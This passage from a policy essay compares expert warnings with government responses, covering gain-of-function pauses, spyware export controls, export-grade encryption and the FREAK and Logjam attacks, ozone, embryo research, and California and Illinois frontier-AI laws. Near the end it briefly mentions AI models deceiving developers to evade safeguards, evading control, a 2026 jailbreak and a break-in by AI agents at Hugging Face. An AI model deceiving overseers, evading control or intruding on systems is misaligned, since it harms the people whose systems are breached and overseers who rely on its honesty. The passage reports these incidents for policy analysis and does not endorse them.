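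The pause was close in scale and method to what the scientists had wanted, but officials gave a different reason for it. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) cites a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. That summer, CDC staff had worked with anthrax that might still have been alive, and someone had found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. Neither incident involved an experiment to make a virus more dangerous. But they suggested that good laboratories make mistakes, and they gave people who already had a proposal the kind of opportunity to advance it that Kingdon describes.

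The term "gain of function" can refer to any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). This breadth caused trouble within days of the 2014 funding pause. Stacey Schultz-Cherry, a flu researcher at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, received an order to stop work that included monitoring the flu viruses then in circulation, according to WGBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014). Monitoring doesn't make a virus more dangerous, and health officials use it to choose the strains for each year's vaccine.

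In 2017, the NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the NIH had later exempted 10 of them. Five of the exempted projects concerned flu and five concerned MERS. Reports from 2014 put the original number at 18, so the count depends partly on when officials made it. The NIH judged that nearly half of the projects didn't need to stop, which suggests that the first orders were too broad. The counts measure the reach of the pause well, since each project stopped because of it, but they don't show whether the pause delayed a treatment or prevented an accident.

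The NIH ended the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a framework for reviewing such research before funding it. The framework applied to work likely to create or use an enhanced version of a pathogen that could spread widely and cause severe disease in people. It exempted routine monitoring and vaccine development, which addressed Schultz-Cherry's complaint. Officials reviewed only about three projects over several years. Supporters could say that few scientists wanted to do such dangerous work, while critics thought the NIH was deciding for itself which projects reviewers would see.

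### The executive order of May 2025

After Covid-19, the argument became much more political, because many people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received some American money. In May 2024, President Biden's science office published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that told the office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

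His order also ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern", such as China, and in others without adequate oversight. It paused such research in the United States until the new policy was ready, and institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The 2014 pause had depended on the virus and the experiment, but the new order also considered the country. That makes sense if foreign laboratories are less safe or harder to inspect, though an accident in a well-run American laboratory could start a pandemic just as easily.

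The NIH asked the institutions it funds to identify by 30 June any projects that might fall under the order. In July, the press reported that the agency had told researchers to suspend all or part of dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, but a drug-resistant strain in a laboratory poses a different danger from a new pandemic virus. The science office's 120-day deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy to replace the temporary ban and broad definition, so researchers were still working under both.

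As with the earlier pause, the number of suspended projects measures how widely the order applied, but not how much harm it did. Those projects also stopped during a year of large cuts to American research, so it would be very hard to attribute a later fall in virus papers to the order.

### A spyware rule that reached security researchers

Around 2011, journalists and researchers found that European companies were selling governments software that could secretly take over a dissident's phone or computer. Campaigners wanted to stop these sales. One option was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* describes the resulting December 2013 agreement to add spyware and internet monitoring systems to the list.

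The drafters had to define spyware without naming a product. They called it "intrusion software", meaning software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and then to take data or make a program run someone else's instructions. They tried to keep the controls narrow by covering the systems that create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. Otherwise, anyone with an infected computer might have become an illegal exporter by taking it abroad.

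People who defend computers use many of the same methods as people who attack them. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a short program that exploits it. She may also use a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. If she then explains the flaw to the program's maker in another country, she has sent technical knowledge abroad.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), published a draft of the American version of the agreement. The draft would have required a licence to send the listed items to nearly every country. In comments on it, EFF (2015), a digital rights group, and its partners supported a rule against surveillance tools that was narrow enough to leave security research and testing alone. EFF argued elsewhere that the draft went well beyond the international text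 because it seemed to control exploits themselves and might cover fuzzing and the reporting of flaws. Britain's version covered none of these.

Commerce tried to clarify the draft by answering common questions. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the department that the language was still too broad and ambiguous after these answers, and that the rule would directly affect his research. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Pardon the Intrusion* (2015) reports that multinational businesses and security firms feared the rule would make it harder for them to find and remove new flaws. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States Update* describes the response as a "deluge".

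Many of the commenters sold security products and so had reason to exaggerate, but the campaigners who had asked for the control shared their worry. Before any rule took effect, Privacy International said that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research, and it urged people to send in comments. The industry also accepted the original aim. Garfield (2016), in *Wassenaar*, told Congress on behalf of large technology companies that they strongly supported controls on "weaponized malicious software" but had significant concerns about the draft.

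The American draft never took effect, so the comments on it only predict what it would have done. The best evidence of actual harm comes from Japan, which had already put the 2013 agreement into law. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that companies can fix them, because moving the results across borders was legally difficult. The control clearly affected research here, but this is one case, and it doesn't show how many researchers quietly stopped sharing flaws.

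The control also did some of what campaigners had wanted. In 2016 the Italian government withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company that had sold spyware to repressive governments. The company then needed separate permission for each sale outside the European Union. Without the 2013 agreement, Italian officials would have had much less power to do this. Spyware companies still found customers, partly because some of these companies operated from countries outside the arrangement.

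Commerce abandoned its draft, and the United States renegotiated the text with the other members. In December 2017 they agreed that the controls on technology would not apply to reporting flaws or responding to cyberattacks. They also narrowed the controls on software from anything for the "operation" of intrusion software to tools for commanding and controlling it, and excluded ordinary software updates. The United States adopted its own rule in October 2021, with an exception that allows most legitimate security work. This was eight years after the first agreement, but the text had been corrected before the American rule could do any harm.

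### Encryption that was weak on purpose

In the 1990s, most cryptographers wanted the government to stop controlling encryption, whereas experts in the other three cases wanted controls. American law treated strong encryption as a kind of weapon, and companies could generally export it only in a weakened form. The limit was 40 bits for the keys that scramble a message and 512 bits for RSA keys, which two computers can use to agree on a secret. *FREAK Attack* (Woodfield, 2015) describes how the 512-bit limit applied to the software that secures web pages.

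A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. In 1995 a French researcher used about 120 computers to find a 40-bit key in eight days. In January 1996, seven cryptographers and computer scientists warned that 40-bit keys gave practically no protection against a determined attacker, and recommended at least 75 bits for new systems. They also expected weak encryption, once installed, to stay in use for many years.

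US export controls on encryption cost American firms sales and could only delay the spread of strong encryption, because foreign companies could write it too. Still, the government reasonably wanted its intelligence agencies to be able to read foreign messages. Breaking enemy codes had shortened the Second World War, and terrorists and hostile governments could buy the same software as everyone else. In 1996 an expert committee of the National Research Council took this argument seriously and recommended relaxing the controls step by step rather than abolishing them.

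The rule let Americans use strong encryption, but an American website could have foreign visitors, and a foreign website could have American ones. Netscape therefore included both strong and weak "export-grade" methods in its 1995 system for securing web pages, the first to be widely used. When a browser connects to a website, the two computers compare lists of the methods they support and choose one. The designers of the next versions kept the export-grade methods on the list.

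In 2000 the government removed most of the limits. Companies no longer had any reason to use export-grade encryption, but they were under little pressure to delete it, since modern browsers didn't request it. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Attack of the week* (2015) that specialists believed almost no servers still offered it.

### FREAK and Logjam

In March 2015 a team of French and Microsoft researchers showed that the specialists were wrong with an attack called FREAK. An attacker who can intercept a connection interferes with the opening exchange so that the server offers a weak key. Browsers should reject a key they did not request, but several popular ones had a bug that made them accept it, according to CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015). The attacker can then break the key and read the traffic without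 the user seeing anything unusual.

Censys' *The FREAK Attack*, which scanned the internet for servers that still accepted export-grade encryption, gives the share on 3 March and again later:

| Servers with secure web pages | 3 March 2015 | Later scan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| All with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |

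The large fall in the middle row suggests that a few companies with very many servers fixed them quickly. The most popular sites changed much less, probably because thousands of separate owners had to act. The affected sites included that of the National Security Agency, which had supported the limits in the 1990s.

Two months later another team published Logjam, which used a similar trick against a different way of agreeing on keys. They estimated that about 8% of the million most popular sites were vulnerable. Most of these servers relied on the same publicly known number, so an attacker could do a week of calculation in advance and then break individual connections in about a minute. Logjam exploited a flaw in the system's design, so it didn't require the kind of browser bug that FREAK did. A third attack, DROWN, followed in March 2016. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st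 century*, a set of lecture slides, reports that 25% of popular sites were vulnerable to it. The three percentages can't be added, because the same server could be vulnerable to more than one attack.

These counts isolate the effect of a control better than any evidence from the biological cases. The cost of an anthrax paper can rise for many reasons, but nobody would have written a 512-bit "export" method into web software unless a rule required it. Adrian argues in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the rules also damaged the design of the system itself, and so harmed people using modern encryption.

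However, the rule was only one cause of the danger. Programmers introduced the bug that FREAK used, and server owners had had fifteen years to switch off the old methods. The scans also count vulnerable servers, not people whose messages were read. Their strongest result is that a limit written for foreigners had left many Americans with weaker protection, long after the officials who wrote it had changed their minds. Higgs's ratchet depends on officials or interest groups who want to keep a power, but this limit survived in software even though everyone was willing to give it up.

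### Who could object, and when

The table compares what experts asked for with the form of each control that caused the most trouble.

| | Select agents, 2001–2002 | Gain of function, 2014 | Intrusion software, 2015 draft | Encryption in the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Experts and Congress both wanted to keep pathogens from attackers; Congress also sorted people by nationality and criminal record | Both wanted to prevent a laboratory-made pandemic | Campaigners wanted to stop spyware; the draft also reached tools for finding flaws | Cryptographers wanted to protect users; officials wanted to read foreign messages |
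| Legal instrument | Experts had designed a register of transfers; Congress added criminal law and controls on possession | A pause and an assessment, as requested | An export control, as requested | Cryptographers wanted freer exports; the government kept a licensing system |
| Scope | Far more laboratories than experts had predicted | Only federally funded work, but at first including some monitoring of flu | Possibly much of the security industry | Foreign users in law, many Americans in practice |
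| Who decides | Health officials, after checks by the attorney general | Funding agencies | Export officials | Export officials, with advice from intelligence agencies |

Campaigners asked for an export control on spyware and got it. This was the right legal instrument, but its definition also covered ordinary work. The 2014 pause had the same problem on a smaller scale, because a sensible request became a stop-work order that also covered routine monitoring. In both cases, the people affected could describe the problem precisely, because they knew which of their everyday tasks the wording would forbid.

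The people affected by these controls had very different opportunities to seek changes. The Commerce Department published a draft of its spyware rule and allowed two months for comments, but its 2026 letter to Anthropic took effect the day it arrived. Flu researchers could ask for exemptions only after they had stopped work. Scientists who handled select agents waited until 2010 for the risk tiers, and Dias and colleagues published their figures the same year. Congress could have had such figures much sooner if the 2002 law had required someone to collect them.

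## Policies that stayed close to the warning

The controls on pathogens, security software and encryption seem to have gone wrong partly because the people affected had little chance to contest them in time. That can't be the reason, though, if the rules that worked were just as hard to contest. Testing this explanation requires cases where a government did roughly what people had asked. The 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA are one such case, and four others concern the ozone layer, human embryos, and frontier AI in California and Illinois.

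### CFCs and the ozone layer

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a warning in Nature about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then repeat the process, destroying tens of thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

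That September they called for a ban on releasing CFCs. Manufacturers replied that the theory was unproven, which was true at the time. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but refrigerators, foams and most other countries' sprays continued to use CFCs. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to cooperate on research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was severely depleted each spring.

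The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the first international limits. Industrial countries had to halve their consumption of five CFCs from 1986 levels by 1999 and freeze their consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries got ten more years. Members also had to restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, so a country that imported CFCs had a reason to join.

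Halving consumption fell well short of a ban, but the protocol let members tighten the limits without a new treaty. Governments had to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using reports from expert panels on the atmosphere, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its cost. If they couldn't reach consensus, a large majority could tighten the limits on a listed chemical for every member. In 1990 the members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for industrial countries forward to 1996.

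By 1996 the response closely matched the request, but that took 22 years. In 1980 the response was little more than a ban on spray cans in a few countries. The AI policies of 2026 have had only months to develop.

Industry had also dropped its opposition, and DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, backed international limits in 1986. American companies already faced restrictions at home and feared more, and a treaty would bind their foreign competitors too. They also hoped to sell substitutes. Historians disagree about how much each motive mattered, but Molina and Rowland had not planned on either.

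The results are unusually easy to check because scientists can measure CFCs in the air. A United Nations-backed assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

### The 14-day limit

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in England in 1978. The technique left doctors with spare embryos that researchers wanted to study. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to recommend what the law should allow. The committee was responding to public unease more than raising its own alarm, so its 1984 report is a less typical warning than the ozone paper.

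The Warnock report made very specific recommendations: a statute, a licensing authority with strong lay representation, and criminal penalties for keeping a human embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days, not counting time frozen. At about that age an embryo forms the primitive streak, a line of cells from which the body's layout develops, and after that it can no longer split into twins. The committee admitted that development is continuous and that no one stage is more important than the rest, but it wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety. Three of the sixteen members opposed all research on embryos.

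Parliament nearly banned embryo research instead. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have done so, but it failed because its opponents used up the time for debate. Medical bodies then set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists and patients campaigned for research, stressing that it could help tackle inherited disease. In 1990 MPs voted by 364 to 193 to allow the research.

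The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the statutory licensing authority, imposed the 14-day limit and set prison terms of up to ten years. If the authority refused a licence, the researcher or clinic could argue the case before it and then appeal to a court on a point of law. The act matched the committee's request on all four comparisons.

The act set no date for reviewing the limit. This caused little trouble for 25 years, because nobody could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended the experiments to stay within the limit, and in 2024 the authority proposed extending it to 28 days. The limit barely restricted researchers when Parliament adopted it, which may explain their acceptance of it at least as well as the quality of the drafting does.

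### California's second attempt

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he said he was working with the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li and others on evidence-based guardrails, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). In a California State Senate press release, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, called the veto a missed opportunity but said he looked forward to engaging with the governor's group.

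The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), came out in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and report incidents to the government, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators. It called for defining incidents narrowly at first, because other reporting systems had collected so many trivial reports that officials could miss the serious ones. It also recommended that officials be able to change the thresholds, or replace them with different measures, as the technology changed.

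Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, the following month to incorporate the report's findings, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* explains. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, shows that the legislature cited the report in the bill's legislative findings. This is much better evidence of influence than exists for most AI policies since 2023.

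The act applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A catastrophic risk, under the act, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades control. Large developers must:

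- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- summarise their risk assessments in public when they release a new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, and none may retaliate against employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger.

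The legislature followed the experts selectively. Bommasani and colleagues named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information as key instruments for increasing transparency. The act's findings repeat their sentence almost word for word but leave out third-party evaluations. The act requires a developer to describe its approach to using outside evaluators, but the developer could apparently comply by explaining that it makes little use of them.

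The act also does little to address Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It keeps the same computing threshold, adds a revenue threshold, and still applies regardless of whether anyone uses a model in a risky setting. The burden on developers changed most. SB 1047 would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee them, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), and SB 53 has no equivalent. It is therefore close to what the governor's experts recommended, but much further from what the sponsors of SB 1047 wanted.

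### An auditor in Illinois

Illinois went further with SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state senate and 110 to 0 in the house, all in May 2026, so the bill can't have been a reaction to the June export order. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. That made Illinois the third state with such a law, after California and New York (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

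The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies California's definitions almost word for word. The main differences are in the duties.

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Large developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Critical incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that it has occurred |
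| Imminent danger to life | Report within 24 hours | The same |
| Independent audit | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one |
| Revision | Yearly advice on three definitions, due from 2027 | Yearly report with any recommended changes, due from 2029 |

The Illinois audit revives part of California's SB 1047. According to LegiPlex's summary, that bill would have required developers to keep each audit report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Illinois uses nearly the same period. As Kingdon's theory would suggest, a proposal that failed in California remained available for Illinois to use.

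Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require it to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. These rules guarantee more independence than the White House Accord does, although the developer still chooses and pays its auditor.

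The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which mostly means publishing a framework and following it. A company that set itself low standards could therefore pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would address this by having government-licensed auditors judge whether a company's measures achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). That is a better test, but harder to apply, since somebody would have to decide what level is acceptable.

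### Too weak, or too many states

Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars worry about "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal and change nothing. Neither state can block a dangerous model before release. California's maximum penalty for each violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company it could apply to.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also very narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around safeguards can count without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Fable 5 jailbreak would not have qualified on the known facts, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents probably wouldn't have either, so California's officials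 would probably have had no right to a report on either of the two best-known incidents of 2026. The experts advised starting narrowly, but they also suggested that agencies be able to widen the criteria. California's yearly review covers three definitions concerning which models and developers the act applies to, but not the definition of "critical safety incident".

The opposite complaint is that the states are creating a patchwork of rules, and Levi and colleagues describe the Illinois law as part of one. In California, the trade group TechNet opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, which cautioned that some groups might not yet have considered the latest changes to the bill. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that each law applies to any developer whose models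 people can use in the state, so a company can't avoid the law by moving to Texas.

So far the state laws are fairly uniform. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as having the same structure as California's, and where the two differ, following the stricter rule usually satisfies both. For example, a developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's deadline. Both states let companies comply through an equivalent federal rule on incidents if officials have approved it. Illinois accepts a federal rule only if it requires comparable audits, a condition the voluntary accord would not meet.

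The states' rules could still diverge. If California raises its computing threshold in 2028 and Illinois keeps the old one, companies will have two lists of covered models. The yearly reviews that keep each law up to date make this more likely, unless the states coordinate them. A federal law could prevent these differences, and the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

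OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald, though they would have to comply with it. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047. The amendments may be part of the reason. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the audits and protected proprietary information after Anthropic and others raised concerns, delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, and made clear that private citizens couldn't sue.

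The companies may also gain from the rule. California's legislature noted that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but some reported too little. A law makes those developers do what their competitors already do. Similarly, the legal floor in Laufer and colleagues' model lets companies invest in safety without losing out.

### Six features compared

These cases suggest six features that might keep a response close to a request. One is that the request named a legal instrument. The other five are features of the rule: a defined threshold, a standing body with relevant expertise, a right to contest decisions, scheduled revision, and an organised interest that gains from the rule. The table shows scores for the four cases in which the response matched the request, then for four in which it departed from it.

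| Case | Named instrument | Defined threshold | Standing body | Right to contest | Scheduled revision | Interests that gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| British embryo act, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
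| Encryption limits, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Select agent laws, 2001–2002 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Spyware draft, 2015 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Export order, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Unclear |

Naming a policy instrument in a warning doesn't seem to help. Amodei and the campaigners against spyware both named one, and neither got the rule they wanted. Molina and Rowland asked for a ban without saying how governments should agree on one.

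All four matches had a clear threshold, but so did the encryption limits, which specified key lengths to the bit and left websites vulnerable for fifteen years. A precise number makes a rule easier to follow, whether or not the rule is sensible. The 10^26 threshold may also become outdated, because it doesn't count the computing power used when a model is answering. Bommasani and colleagues note that developers now get much of their improvement from that computing power. Scheduled revision could keep the threshold current, but the embryo act matched its request without any. The select agent laws required officials to review the list of pathogens every two years, and scientists still waited until 2010 for tiers based on risk.

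The right to contest has more support. Three of the policies that matched their warnings included it in full. A British researcher could appeal, and a company in California or Illinois can defend itself in court before paying a penalty for breaking the safety rules. Of the policies that departed from their warnings, only the spyware draft included the right in full, and the objections to that draft succeeded. Anthropic could have sued over the export order, but only after its models had gone offline.

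Organised interests separate the two groups almost as well, but this is the easiest feature to see with hindsight, since a historian can usually find someone who profited from a successful rule. CFC manufacturers fought the ozone theory for about a decade before they supported a treaty, so their support can't explain the 1978 ban on spray cans and may have partly resulted from it.

More seriously, the comparison can't show which of the six features matters, because six yes-or-no features can combine in 64 ways and there are only eight cases. The cases also aren't independent, since Illinois copied California. Leaving out requests that governments rejected makes the features look more effective. SB 1047, for example, named its instrument, defined its threshold and provided for a standing board, but Newsom vetoed it.

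Other differences might better explain why these policies stayed close to the warnings. Two of the policies followed reports by government-appointed experts, who have reason to recommend something the government might accept. The embryo limit stopped almost no one when Parliament adopted it. Similarly, Crowell & Moring count only a handful of models above 10^26 operations today, though they cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. No foreign enemy stood to gain from CFCs or embryos, whereas officials who limited encryption or ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners were thinking about foreign armies and spies.

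The two AI laws are also too new to judge by their results. California's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, and because the law defines incidents so narrowly, the summary could be nearly empty even after a bad year. The Illinois audits start a year later. If every auditor finds substantial compliance, readers will have to examine the frameworks to tell whether the companies behaved well or set themselves easy rules.
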